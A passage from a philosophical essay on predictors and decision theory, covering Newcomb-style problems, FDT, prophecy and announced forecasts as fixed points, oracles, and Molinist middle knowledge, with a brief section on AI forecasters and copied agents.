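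The philosopher William MacAskill raised a vivid objection to FDT in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated you, and put the bomb on the left because it expected you to take the right. FDT recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb, because people who follow a procedure that picks the left box almost never find a bomb there, and they save $100. Similarly, as Neal notes, Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes were transparent.

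A defender of FDT can say that you should judge a procedure by how well it does across all the cases you might face, and this one does very well. That is a good reason to want to be someone who would take the left box, but a much weaker reason to take it when you can see the bomb. It is a further question whether you should choose a policy before the prediction and then keep to it.

### Decreeing the choice

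In Calvinist theology, God decided before creation who would be saved, and nobody can earn salvation by what they do. But good works can be a sign that someone is among the saved, or "elect", because God gives the elect the grace to do them. Suppose a believer would slightly prefer a life of sin, whether or not they are going to be saved. Should they do good works because these would be a sign of election?

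God's decree causes both the works and the salvation, and the works don't cause the decree. CDT therefore recommends sin, assuming that the believer cares only about their own pleasure and salvation. EDT recommends good works, because they are much better news. Max Weber argued that the search for signs of salvation helped make Calvinists hard-working, so perhaps many behaved as EDT recommends.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper used a similar story in 1978 to argue for CDT. In Craig's summary, King Solomon wants to commit adultery but has learned that the people tend to revolt against kings without charisma. Charisma is purely genetic, and refraining from adultery is evidence of having it. Solomon would be pleased to learn that he was about to refrain, but Gibbard and Harper think it would be irrational to refrain for that reason, since refraining would do nothing to make him charismatic.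 They judge an act by what it can be expected to bring about, not by how much "news of the act ought to cheer the agent". Since Newcomb's problem has the same structure, they take both boxes.

The Calvinist may have a way out that Solomon lacks. If grace leads the elect to do good out of love for God, then works done only for reassurance may not indicate whether someone is elect, since both the elect and the damned could want reassurance. In that case, EDT gives the believer no reason to do good works as a sign of election, and the two theories agree.

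A decree also raises more doubt about your freedom than the other ways of knowing, because it causes your choice. A predictor can see your choice, infer it or run a copy of you without influencing what you do. By Todd's rule that only causes can take away the ability to do otherwise, a decree is the only one of these that could make you unfree by itself. If it does, there is little point in asking whether the believer should have sinned.

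Kuźniar compares two predictors, a supreme scientist and a God who could not possibly be wrong. The scientist predicts your choice from the laws of nature and the earlier state of your brain, as an astronomer predicts a planet's position. Kuźniar argues that if you had chosen differently, those earlier facts and the forecast would have been the same and the scientist would have been wrong, so you should take both boxes.

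Kuźniar explains God's foreknowledge using an account by the philosopher Leibniz. God has an idea of every possible world, including everything that would happen in it, and creates the best one. He knows what you will do because he knows which world he chose. If you had taken one box instead of two, God would have created a different world, knowing that you would take one box in it. The million would then have been there, so you should take one box.

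God's knowledge comes from his own decision here too, yet Kuźniar recommends one-boxing because he relies on a backtracking counterfactual. A strict follower of CDT considers only what a choice causes, and would still take both boxes because the choice doesn't cause God to create one world instead of another. The believer could borrow Kuźniar's reasoning, but not if the connection between election and good works were only loosely statistical. If God makes sure in every possible world that the elect and nobody else do good works, then a believer who lived a good life would have been elect, which would be a reason to live one.

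Kuźniar attributes the difference between God and the scientist to the source of their knowledge, but it seems to come mostly from God's infallibility. Suppose a scientist knows every relevant fact and predicts from laws that leave only one outcome possible. You could have chosen differently only if the past had been different or a law had failed. Kuźniar keeps the past the same, so if you had chosen differently, a law would have failed and the scientist would have been wrong. He can't say the same about God, because God isn't wrong in any possible world. If a scientist could also be infallible in this sense, Kuźniar would have to recommend taking one box against that scientist too.

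He argues more persuasively, using Plantinga's ants, that you can't tell whether a past fact depends on you by examining the fact alone. The ants' arrival in Paul's yard last Saturday is clearly a past event. If there is no God, nothing Paul does this afternoon makes any difference to it, but if God protects the ants because he foresees what Paul will do, their arrival may depend on Paul's choice.

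### Forecasts by AI and of AI

An AI system that forecasts your choice from data is a more elaborate version of Neal's predictor, because it also infers the choice from earlier facts. Neal points out that 20 yes-or-no attributes divide people into more than a million groups, too many to study one at a time. He suggests using a statistical model of how the attributes combine, and a neural network can do the same with far more attributes. However accurate the system is, your choice doesn't change the data it used, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box if the system's accuracy still applies to someone who knows what you know about yourself. It may not apply if you have seen enough of the system's other forecasts to guess what it predicted for you.

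A language model might also imitate your reasoning to make its forecast, and you could then ask whether you are the imitation. CDT would recommend taking both boxes only if you were more than 99.9 percent sure that you weren't. Most people would be that sure, because they doubt that a system predicting a few sentences of their reasoning also produces the experience of sitting in a room. Whether they are right is a question about minds that a record of accurate forecasts can't settle.

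An AI agent is in a very different position if another system can run its exact program. Neal notes that digital computers are designed to allow copying. Someone could duplicate the agent's state, run the duplicate in an identical artificial environment on a faster machine, and learn exactly what the agent will do before it chooses. The duplicate would need the same inputs and random numbers as well as the same program. Neal leaves open what the agent should do, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

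If the agent can't tell which run it is, and wants the original to get the money, CDT recommends taking one box, for the same reason as with the simulated human. Consciousness matters less here than it did for a person, since we can say that a program is uncertain about which run it is without settling whether it has experiences. But the original might have a live internet connection that the duplicate lacks. A CDT agent that used the connection to work out that it was the original would take both boxes. If the duplicate had already gone through the same reasoning, it would have predicted this, and the closed box would be empty. An FDT agent would take one box, provided that the difference in inputs didn't mean it was running a different procedure from the duplicate.

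The other system may not need to run the program, since it could read the code and prove what the agent will do. There would then be no duplicate for the agent to mistake itself for, and the code would be an earlier fact that the agent's choice can't change. CDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes. FDT would recommend taking one, because the proof is about the same procedure the agent uses to decide.

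## What should you do when the predictor announces its forecast?

In most of the cases so far, the predictor keeps its forecast secret. If it announces the forecast before you act, you can take that forecast into account when you choose.

### Prophecy

According to the Gospels, on the night of his arrest Jesus told Peter that Peter would deny him three times before the cock crowed. Peter swore he would die first, but then did what Jesus had foretold.

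Placing God outside time doesn't remove this forecast from the past, because Jesus spoke the words on a particular evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an interesting puzzle for Christians who hold that God is timeless. Van Inwagen raises the same difficulty when he imagines a stone slab inscribed with one of his own future acts, which he calls a "Freedom-denying Prophetic Object".

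Jonathan Edwards argued that if God *could* write down today what people will do in a hundred years, those acts must already be necessary, whether or not God actually reveals anything. Stump and Kretzmann, in *Prophecy, Past Truth, and Eternity*, reply that God's timeless present is simultaneous, in a special sense, with both today and the day of the act. But today and that day aren't simultaneous with each other, so it doesn't follow that the act is already settled today. This reply covers a prophecy that God merely could make, but not the slab, which exists today in the ordinary sense.

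The slab also causes trouble for Ockham's answer. God's past belief may be a soft fact, but the fact that letters were cut in stone seems as hard as any. David Widerker and van Inwagen both argue that freedom would require altering a clearly hard fact. In *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*, Pendergraft and Coates point out that this argument, if it worked, would defeat Ockham's answer even if God's beliefs are soft facts. They defend Ockham's answer against it.

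Plantinga could treat the slab as he treated the ants in Paul's yard, and reply that if van Inwagen were going to do something else, God would have inscribed different words. If the slab is buried and nobody reads it, this reply works as well as it did for the ants. But if van Inwagen reads it, the words may influence what he does. Under Law's principle, facts that help explain your choice are fixed, so you can be free when the forecast is secret, but not when an infallible forecast helps bring about the act. Peter heard the forecast but may still have been free, because in the Gospels he remembers it only after the cock crows.

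Widerker used prophecy to argue against the view that God is timeless. Suppose that in 1990 God tells a prophet that Corazon Aquino, then president of the Philippines, will introduce land reform in 1995. The prophet then has foreknowledge, even if a timeless God does not. Widerker's opponents must say that God never reveals such things, that Aquino will not act freely, or that she has power over what the prophet knew in 1990. Stump and Kretzmann refuse to give Aquino power over the past, and they don't want to deny prophecy or make all prophesied acts unfree. They answer that hardly any prophecy threatens a particular free act.

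Many prophecies are too vague to settle what a person does on a particular occasion. An oracle foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, but not when or where, so he could have walked away from the fight in which he did it. Even a more detailed prophecy may not determine the person's will. In the book of Acts, Saul has a vision of a man named Ananias coming in and laying a hand on him. Ananias is reluctant to go because Saul has persecuted Christians, but he goes willingly after God explains. Stump and Kretzmann note that the vision would also have come true if Saul's host had kidnapped Ananias and forced his hand onto Saul. The prophecy made the act inevitable without settling whether Ananias would want to do it. On their account, he acted freely because nothing outside him determined his will, the will was his own, and he did what he wanted.

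They accept that a prophecy would take away someone's freedom if it specified an act of will in every relevant detail and the person did not find every alternative unthinkable. But they doubt that the Bible contains any such prophecy, and they think a good God would not make one.

Peter's denial comes very close. Oppy and Saward argue in *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions* that Jesus clearly implied that the denial would be culpable and voluntary. If so, nobody could have fulfilled the prophecy by forcing the words out of Peter. Peter could also conceive of staying loyal, since he had just sworn to. Stump and Kretzmann could reply that the prophecy, like the one about Oedipus, left the exact moments open. But that reply gets weaker as the night goes on. If Peter had denied Jesus only twice and the cock was about to crow, he would have had one opportunity left to deny him again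 and could not have let it pass.

Oppy and Saward use prophecies of free acts to attack middle knowledge, Molina's doctrine that God knows what people would freely do. If God prophesies that someone will freely do right, they will freely do right. God could therefore have made such a prophecy about every choice, and everyone would always have freely done right. A defender might answer that so many prophecies would leave nobody free. Oppy and Saward reply with a story in which God tells an angel everything that will happen, destroys the angel, and creates the world. If people would have been free without the angel, it is hard to see how telling the angel could have made them unfree.

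The angel story supports the idea that a forecast is harmless if it never reaches the people it is about, but the larger argument has a gap. God can truthfully prophesy that someone will do right only if they would do right once he had said so. If Peter would have denied Jesus whatever anyone told him, God could not have truthfully announced that Peter would stay loyal. Oppy and Saward rightly point out that nobody does wrong in circumstances that include a divine prophecy that they will do right. But if someone would do wrong after hearing the prophecy, this shows only that those circumstances cannot arise.

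In the book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, but they repent and God spares them. His announcement was false as a forecast. As a conditional threat, meaning that the city would fall unless its people changed their ways, it was true and had its intended effect. Some biblical prophecies state the condition openly, such as the promise that David's descendants will keep his throne if they keep God's covenant. Unlike a forecast, which fails if its hearers prevent what it describes, a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, and this is also true of threats between rivals. A God who foresaw that Nineveh would repent never believed that it would fall, so Jonah's words don't support fatalism.

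### Which forecasts can a predictor truthfully announce?

Jonah's announcement changed what the people of Nineveh did, and a predictor that wants to announce a true forecast has to allow for such effects. Let f be the forecast you hear, and let r(f) be what you do after hearing it. The announcement is accurate only if

r(f) = f.

Mathematicians call an f that meets this condition a fixed point of r.

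Suppose the machine from earlier sections can announce either "you will answer the phone" or "you will not". If you ignore announcements, you will do the same thing after either one, so exactly one of them would be accurate. If you always do what the machine announces, either announcement would be accurate, and its choice of announcement determines what you do. If you always do the opposite, you will leave the phone alone after hearing that you will answer it, and answer it after hearing that you won't, so neither announcement would be accurate.

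Even God could not truthfully tell such a person whether they will answer the phone. This doesn't limit what God can know, since he could know what they would do after each announcement, and could put a correct forecast in a sealed envelope or share it with an angel.

The ability to defeat an announced forecast also doesn't show that someone has libertarian freedom. You could wire a lamp to turn off when it receives the signal "on" and to turn on when it receives the signal "off". It would defeat every "on" or "off" forecast sent to it, even though its wiring determines everything it does.

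Two papers from 1954 showed that a predictor can often announce an accurate forecast if the forecast is a quantity: Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*. Simon considered opinion polls, which may lead some voters to join the side that is ahead and others to rally to the side that is behind. A pollster who knows how voters will react can adjust the published figure so that it is still right after they have read it.

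The same method works for the probability that one person will do something. Suppose that if you hear that there is a probability p that you will answer the phone, the probability that you answer becomes

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

You tend to do the opposite of what the machine announces. If it announces that you are certain to answer, you answer 10 percent of the time, and if it announces that you are certain not to, you answer 90 percent of the time. If it announces a probability p of answering, you answer with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. The announcement is therefore accurate only when p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which means the machine must announce 50 percent.

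In this example, the machine could find the right forecast by trial and error. If it first announces 90 percent, you will answer 18 percent of the time. If it then announces 18 percent, you will answer 75.6 percent of the time, and if it announces 75.6 percent, you will answer about 29.5 percent of the time. Each result is a fifth closer to 50 percent than the one before. This works only if you keep responding in the same way while the machine experiments on you.

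An accurate announcement must exist if r is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announced probability never makes your response jump. Because r(p) is a probability, the difference r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there r(p) = p. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

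If r isn't continuous, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose you leave the phone alone when you hear that the probability you'll answer is 50 percent or more, and answer it when you hear a lower one. Your response jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 and never equals the announced probability. An election isn't continuous either, because votes come in whole numbers, but with millions of voters the jumps may be too small to matter. We would need experiments to find out how smoothly people respond to forecasts about themselves.

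These results are more useful to pollsters than to prophets. Hearing that you are 50 percent likely to answer the phone tells you very little about what you will do, whereas Jesus told Peter exactly what he would do. If God announced only a probability, he would be withholding what he knew, and a fatalist could still base an argument on that undisclosed knowledge.

### News from the future

An announcement may also give you information about the results of your choice. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, asks whether this kind of news creates a new problem for CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about future events and is caused by them. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because your evidence comes from past winters. Gallow imagines an oracle who perceives the future much as other people remember the past. By his definition,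 a machine that forecasts your choice from a brain scan has no foreknowledge, and neither does God if Craig is right that your acts don't cause God's beliefs.

Gallow's main example is set on Christmas Eve. Two gifts are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have a sticker to put on one of them, which makes no difference to who opens what. The oracle tells you that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. If you want the toy, should you put the sticker on your own gift?

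According to EDT, you should, because doing so would be excellent news about what is inside. Under CDT, it makes no difference, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a rule that normally agrees with CDT but agrees with EDT here. The difference is when you take the oracle's news into account.

Suppose that having the toy is worth 1 to you and not having it is worth 0, and that all four combinations of toy and sticker are equally likely before the oracle speaks. Under Hitchcock's rule, you first imagine putting the sticker on your own gift, which leaves a 50 percent chance that the toy is there. You then add the oracle's news, which rules out the coal, so the act is worth 1. By the same method, putting the sticker on your sister's gift is worth 0. Under CDT, you take the news into account first, which leaves two equally likely possibilities: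 you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, or your sister has the toy and you will put the sticker on hers. You then evaluate each act in both possibilities. Moving the sticker doesn't change who has the toy, so both acts are worth ½.

Gallow sides with CDT. He compares the case with one in which a reliable predictor has put $100 in both of two boxes if it expected you to take the left one, and $10 in both if it expected you to take the right one. The left box feels like the better choice, but both boxes contain the same amount. Gallow thinks people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over the facts. To avoid this confusion, he suggests imagining that you are watching someone else choose and can already see what is inside. If your sister had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and you could see which gift held the toy, you would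 think she was wasting her money. A defender of EDT will reply that your sister can't see inside, and that her choice should reflect her own evidence.

The condition r(f) = f gives another reason to agree with Gallow. Suppose you resolve to put the sticker on your own gift if the oracle announces that the stickered gift holds the toy, and on your sister's if it announces coal. If your gift holds the coal, neither announcement can be accurate, because you would put the sticker on the coal after hearing "toy" and on the toy after hearing "coal". An oracle that is always right can therefore make one of these announcements to you only if your gift already holds the toy. Your resolution would keep the oracle silent otherwise, but it wouldn't change which gift holds the toy.

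### Lewis's worry and Price's challenge

David Lewis was less confident than Gallow. In 1981 he wrote that he had no firm views about people who think they have foreknowledge of chance events, and that such cases seemed to him "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

Gallow shows that Lewis had reason to worry about his own version of CDT. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. Lewis's version weights the outcomes by their objective chances, which are still 50 percent each, so the bet is worth

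0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25.

Following it, you would therefore take a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow repairs this with an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you will think that you would have won, not that you would have had a 50 percent chance of winning. Since your bet doesn't affect the coin, Gallow holds its actual result fixed when he considers what would have happened if you had bet. You know that the result is tails, so the bet is worth −$50 and you should refuse it.

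Price (2012), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Lewis's willingness to trust a reliable crystal ball over the known chances conflicts with his views about Newcomb's problem. In Price's example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully adds that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the time. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if you go by the chances, but about $1 and $49.50 if you go by Satan's information. Since Lewis would trust the crystal ball, he should bet on tails.

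Now suppose you can also decline to bet. Satan's information is then about what happens *if* you bet. On Lewis's theory, you shouldn't treat your own act as evidence about things it doesn't cause, so Price argues that Lewis has to go back to giving heads a 50 percent chance and bet on heads. It would be strange to switch from tails to heads because someone had offered you an option you were never going to take.

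But a follower of CDT can avoid the switch. Let b be your probability that you will bet. Your overall probability that the coin will land tails is then 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). Tails is the better bet if this is more than two-thirds, which is true when b is above about 34 percent. Since the bet is free, you should be almost sure that you will take it, and CDT then recommends tails. Price would resist this reply, because he shares Levi's view that people don't assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating.

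His last version is harder to escape. A closed box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take a sure $1,000. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of those who take only the closed box and heads for 99 percent of those who take both. On this evidence, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Gallow's version of CDT treats the coin's result as the same whichever you choose, so it recommends taking both.

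Price would take one box. He proposes that A depends causally on B if and only if an expert deciding whether to bring about B would treat B as evidence for A. On this account, your choice does affect the coin. Gallow can't refute Price by insisting that the coin is independent of your choice, since Price denies that. But they would have the same disagreement about a predictor that had filled the box yesterday. This supports Gallow's claim that foreknowledge adds no new problem for CDT, though it doesn't resolve the old one.

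Gallow gives a similar answer to a case in which an oracle tells a pauper that he will survive tomorrow's battle. His chance of surviving is 90 percent if he spends his life savings on armor and 10 percent if he doesn't. If he buys the armor, it may well be what saves him, so he would be repeating the idle argument if he concluded that he should save his money because he will survive either way. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 to him and keeping his savings is worth 1, and let b be his probability that he will buy the armor. Gallow calculates that buying is worth 9 + b and not buying is worth 11 − 9b. Under CDT, the pauper should therefore buy if b is above 20 percent and not buy if it is below.

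It seems wrong for the rational choice to depend on what the pauper expects to do, and Gallow agrees that this is a defect in CDT. He points out that the defect also arises without an oracle. If a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit, then according to CDT you should go to the one you already expect to choose.

The oracle might also foretell a foolish choice, such as taking $1 when you could take $100 instead. Gallow says you should take the $100 and, as you do so, conclude that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what it told you. The philosopher Reuben Stern would instead keep the oracle's news fixed while comparing the options. Gallow objects that if the oracle had announced only that you would be $100 richer in ten minutes, Stern's rule would make taking the $1 as good as taking the $100.

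### When you can see the million

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see what is in both boxes before you choose. A full million-dollar box means the predictor expected you to take only that box, and an empty one means it expected you to take both. Your policy is your rule for what to do in each case, and the condition r(f) = f determines what an accurate predictor can show you given that policy.

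| Your policy | Is the forecast accurate if the box is full? | Is it accurate if the box is empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever you see | Yes | No |
| Take both whatever you see | No | Yes |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | Yes | Yes |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | No | No |

A predictor that can't be wrong can't play this game with someone who has the last policy. To avoid this, the predictor could forecast only what you would do if you saw the million, and fill the box if you would leave the $1,000. You could then no longer infer from an empty box that you will take both.

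Suppose you see the million and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Under CDT, you should take both boxes, since both prizes are in front of you. EDT gives the same answer, because if you take both, by far the most likely explanation is that the predictor made one of its occasional mistakes. Gallow's test also favors taking both, and you don't have to imagine a better-informed friend, because you can see the money yourself. But people who would take both when they see the million will rarely see it. Followers of EDT could expect to leave the closed-box game richer than followers of CDT, but here both usually leave with $1,000.

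Craig thinks you should still take one box if the predictor is God. Someone who had resolved to take one box would not change their mind after seeing the money, because they would know that if they took both, the million would turn out to be "hallucinatory or in some way unreal". This is like Gallow's advice about the $100, except that you would doubt what you see instead of doubting the oracle.

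How good the argument is depends on what you would conclude if you found yourself taking both boxes. Let u be the probability, given that you take both, that the million is unreal. If you are sure of getting a real million by taking one box, then for EDT, one-boxing is better when

1,000,000 > 1,000u + 1,001,000(1 − u),

which means that u is more than 0.1 percent. If you are certain that the predictor is an infallible God who keeps to the rules, u is 100 percent, because nothing else could explain how you came to take both. But if you have even slight doubts about who filled the boxes, you may well find it easier to believe that you were wrong about God than that the money in front of you isn't there.

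Craig's remark is also odd as a claim about what would have happened. He holds that if you had taken both boxes, God would have foreseen it and left the million-dollar box empty. But then you would presumably have seen an empty box, not hallucinated a full one. Craig needs the hallucination only because he changes what is in the box while keeping what you see the same.

Seeing the million also makes it harder to argue that you are free. Under Law's principle, the contents of a closed box could be unfixed. But money you can see is likely to be part of your reason for choosing as you do, so under the principle it is then fixed. If the predictor is infallible, you can't take both boxes while the million is there. Craig would say only that you won't, but on Law's view you have no choice to make, so Craig's advice can't guide you.

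## What must a predictor know to act on its forecasts?

A predictor can influence people by acting on its forecasts, even if it never announces them. Believers have often supposed that God governs the world in this way. Some philosophers reply that knowing what will happen would not help God govern, because once God knows it, it is too late to arrange anything else.

### Foreknowledge that comes too late

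Simple foreknowledge is knowledge of what will happen, but not of what would have happened in other circumstances. Hunt (1993), in *Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge*, compares it to eyesight directed at the future. William Hasker calls it "entirely useless for the doctrine of providence" (God's guidance of events). To see a future event, God has to see the outcome of everything that leads up to it, including anything God does. God's decisions must therefore come before the knowledge in the order of explanation, even if the knowledge comes first in time.

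Hunt illustrates the difficulty by extending a story of Richard Taylor's. Osmo owns a book that correctly describes his whole life. He reads that on May 8 he will find a winning lottery ticket at 7th and Elm, a corner he never passes on his way to work. He walks that way and finds it. He found the ticket because he took that route, he took it because he believed the book, and the book reported the discovery because he was going to make it. This explanation is circular, and many philosophers think such circles are impossible.

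Hunt grants this for the sake of argument but denies that using foreknowledge always creates a circle. If you foresee that a court will issue a warrant for your arrest on Monday, you can leave the country today. Your knowledge of the warrant helps you stay free, and your escape does not help cause the warrant.

Hasker's own example is the evacuation of Dunkirk in 1940. God foresees that the Germans will surround the Allied troops, and arranges fog and calm seas so that the troops can escape. Hasker objects that God foresees every detail of the encirclement, including those that depend on the weather, such as what the sentries can see. God would then be choosing the weather using knowledge that already includes it. Hunt answers that God acts only on the fact that the Allies are surrounded, not on what the sentries can see. God could also do something that does not affect the encirclement,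 such as spoiling a consignment of sausages so that food poisoning grounds the German air force.

Hunt seems right about both cases, but his defense is limited because in each, the fact God relies on would have been the same whatever God did about it.

Complete foreknowledge also revives the open theists' objection that nobody can decide to do what they already know they will do. If they are right, the more God foreknows, the less God has left to decide. Hunt thinks they are wrong, but suggests two ways around the problem. God might leave some knowledge unused, like an unopened computer file. Or God might first adopt rules of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", where Y can come before X, and then consult the future to see which rules apply.

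These rules are policies, and the condition from the last section, r(f) = f, restricts which ones God can adopt. Suppose Cain will kill Abel unless God keeps them apart, and God's rule is to keep them apart if and only if he foresees the killing. If God foresees the killing, he separates them and it doesn't happen. If he foresees no killing, he does nothing and Cain kills Abel. Neither forecast would be accurate, so a God with only simple foreknowledge couldn't follow the rule. He needs to know that Cain *would* kill Abel if they were left together.

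### Middle knowledge

Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. He called this middle knowledge because it comes between two other kinds of divine knowledge. The examples here are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Could it have been false? | Is it up to God? |
|---|---|---|---|
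| Natural | 1 + 1 = 2 | No | No |
| Middle | If John asked Stefana to marry him, she would accept | Yes | No |
| Free | John exists | Yes | Yes |

In Molina's order of explanation, God begins with natural and middle knowledge, uses both to decide what to create, and so knows what will happen. God can get someone to do something freely by putting them in a situation where they would freely do it. Robert Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, remarks that anyone who knew how every possible person would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

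Even with this knowledge, God can't arrange for Stefana to accept John freely if she would refuse him however he proposed. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez found it incredible that God would often be limited in this way, whereas Plantinga uses the possibility to explain why a good God might be unable to create free people who never do wrong.

Middle knowledge doesn't answer theological fatalism. Fischer (2009) argues in *More on Molinism* that it offers an elegant account of how God could govern free people, but assumes that they can be free if God foresees their acts. Molina's followers, called Molinists, still need Ockham's answer or another reply to the telephone argument.

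The conditionals also have to be very detailed. Stefana might accept if John proposed, but refuse if he proposed just after insulting her mother. God therefore needs conditionals that describe the situation so fully that no further detail would change what the person would do. Koons (2022), in *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals*, doubts that we can assume such conditionals exist, and raises a further problem for choices that depend on each other. Suppose Ann would go to a party if Bob went and stay at home if he didn't, and Bob would respond to Ann in the same way. God can invite them both, but these conditionals don't settle whether both will go or both will stay at home. God would also need to know what the pair would do if he invited them.

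### What makes the conditionals true?

If John never proposes, Stefana never answers, so it is hard to see what could make it true that she would have accepted. This is the grounding objection. Adams grants that an ordinary prediction can be true because it matches a future event, but if a choice is never made, there is no event to match. Some conditionals are true because the first part logically or causally guarantees the second, as in "if you dropped the glass, it would break." But if John's proposal guaranteed Stefana's answer, her answer would not be free in the libertarian sense.

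Cohen's *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom* sets out the Molinists' two main replies. One is that a conditional can be true because of an event that *would* occur in the stated circumstances. The other is that some truths don't need anything to make them true. Merricks (2011) points out in *Truth and Molinism* that "there are no white ravens" is true simply because no such birds exist. It doesn't have to correspond to some object called "the absence of white ravens". A Molinist can likewise say that "Stefana would accept" is true because she would accept.

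That comparison shows that a truth doesn't need a matching object. It helps less with the original worry, because whether there are white ravens depends on what the world contains, and everything the world contains could be the same whether Stefana would have accepted or refused. How God could know such truths is also puzzling. Mooney (2020), in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom*, proposes a model based on the philosopher William Alston's view that God is directly acquainted with facts.

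David Lewis gave a different reason to doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. If Verdi and Bizet had been compatriots, it doesn't seem right to say either that Bizet would have been Italian or that Verdi would have been French. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that two things can vary in Lewis's example, but only Stefana's answer can vary in the proposal. This removes one source of indeterminacy, but if her choice is undetermined, it may be true only that she *might* accept and might not.

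### Adams's argument from the order of explanation

Adams also argues that if the conditionals were true, nobody would be free. Call one thing "prior" to another if it comes earlier in the order of explanation. Applied to your accepting an offer, a slightly shortened version of the argument runs:

1. If Molina is right, the true conditionals about you are prior to God's decision to create you.
2. God's decision to create you is prior to your existence.
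3. Your existence is prior to all your choices and acts.
4. If one thing is prior to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is prior to the third.
5. So the true conditionals about you are prior to all your choices and acts.
6. If you freely accept the offer, one of those conditionals is that you would accept it in these circumstances.
7. That conditional is inconsistent with your refusing in these circumstances.
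8. If you accept freely, nothing inconsistent with your refusing is prior to your choosing and acting as you do.
9. So, if Molina is right, you don't accept freely.

Craig and Thomas Flint, another Molinist, objected that "prior" changes meaning between steps and that step 8 is false. Flint used a case like Frankfurt's, in which God's mechanism will make Cuthbert buy an iguana unless he decides to buy one himself. Cuthbert does decide to, and he seems to buy it freely, although the mechanism is prior to the purchase and rules out his not buying it.

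Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, restate the argument to meet both objections. They draw diagrams in which arrows run from each fact to the facts it influences and never form a loop. God's creative decision and the conditionals together guarantee everything Eve does, including her sin when the serpent tempts her. Climenhaga and Rubio argue that because the decision and the conditionals come before all her acts, they fully explain those acts, if necessary with the help of some deeper fact that influences both them and her. They add that a person does not act freely if a single set of facts fully explains both the act and everything the person does that influences it. This condition does not rule out Cuthbert's freedom, because nothing fully explains his decision to buy the iguana.

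To show that "prior" can have one meaning throughout, they imagine a friend betting you a dollar that eight people picked at random were all born on different days of the week. There are only seven days, so the friend loses and pays you. The mathematical fact explains the loss without causing it, and the loss causes the payment. It would be odd to deny that the mathematics helps explain the payment just because one step in the explanation is mathematical and the other is causal.

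The most direct Molinist reply is that you make the conditionals about you true. Merricks defends this against a related argument of Hasker's. If someone offers Smith a bribe and he freely takes it, he thereby makes it true that he would take a bribe in those circumstances. Merricks adds that if Hasker's argument worked, it would threaten free will for anyone who thinks such a conditional is true whenever both its parts are true.

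That is a good answer to Hasker, but it doesn't answer Adams's objection to Molinism. Molinists hold that God consults the conditional about Smith before deciding whether to create him. If Smith's act makes the conditional true, God's decision depends on Smith's act, which itself depends on God's decision. This is the same circle Osmo describes. Cohen thinks Molinists should therefore deny that any of these conditionals depends on what the person does. That removes the circle, but Smith then has no part in settling a truth that guarantees he will take the bribe.

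Molinists could instead say that the conditionals come from Eve's own nature. Climenhaga and Rubio reply that Eve did nothing to give herself that nature, so it would be luck that she has it. A Molinist who gave up libertarian freedom could accept this, but preserving that freedom was the main reason to believe in middle knowledge. The argument doesn't apply to simple foreknowledge, because God's knowledge of Eve's sin comes after the sin in the order of explanation, but that order also makes the knowledge hard for God to use.

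### What should the seller ask?

A predictor choosing an offer is in the same position as a God deciding what to create. Both need conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what someone would do if a given offer or situation arose. For example, if a seller can ask $40, $60 or $80 for a lamp and correctly forecasts that the buyer would accept $40 or $60 but refuse $80, the seller should ask $60.

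Now suppose the seller knows only that she will buy the lamp. That would be true whether the seller were going to ask $40 or $60, so the seller can't use it to choose between those prices. Even if the seller foresees that she will buy it for $60, the seller still doesn't know whether she would have paid $80. And if the seller asks $60 only because of that forecast, the explanation is as circular as Osmo's.

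The seller might try to use the forecast by following a rule:

| Rule | Is "she will buy" accurate? | Is "she won't buy" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask $80 after "she will buy", $40 after "she won't" | No | No |
| Ask $40 after "she will buy", $80 after "she won't" | Yes | Yes |
| Ask $60 after either | Yes | No |

An infallible forecaster can't supply a forecast to someone who follows the first rule. Under the second, the seller gets either $40 or nothing. The third earns the most but doesn't use the forecast, and the seller would need the conditional forecasts to know it was the best rule.

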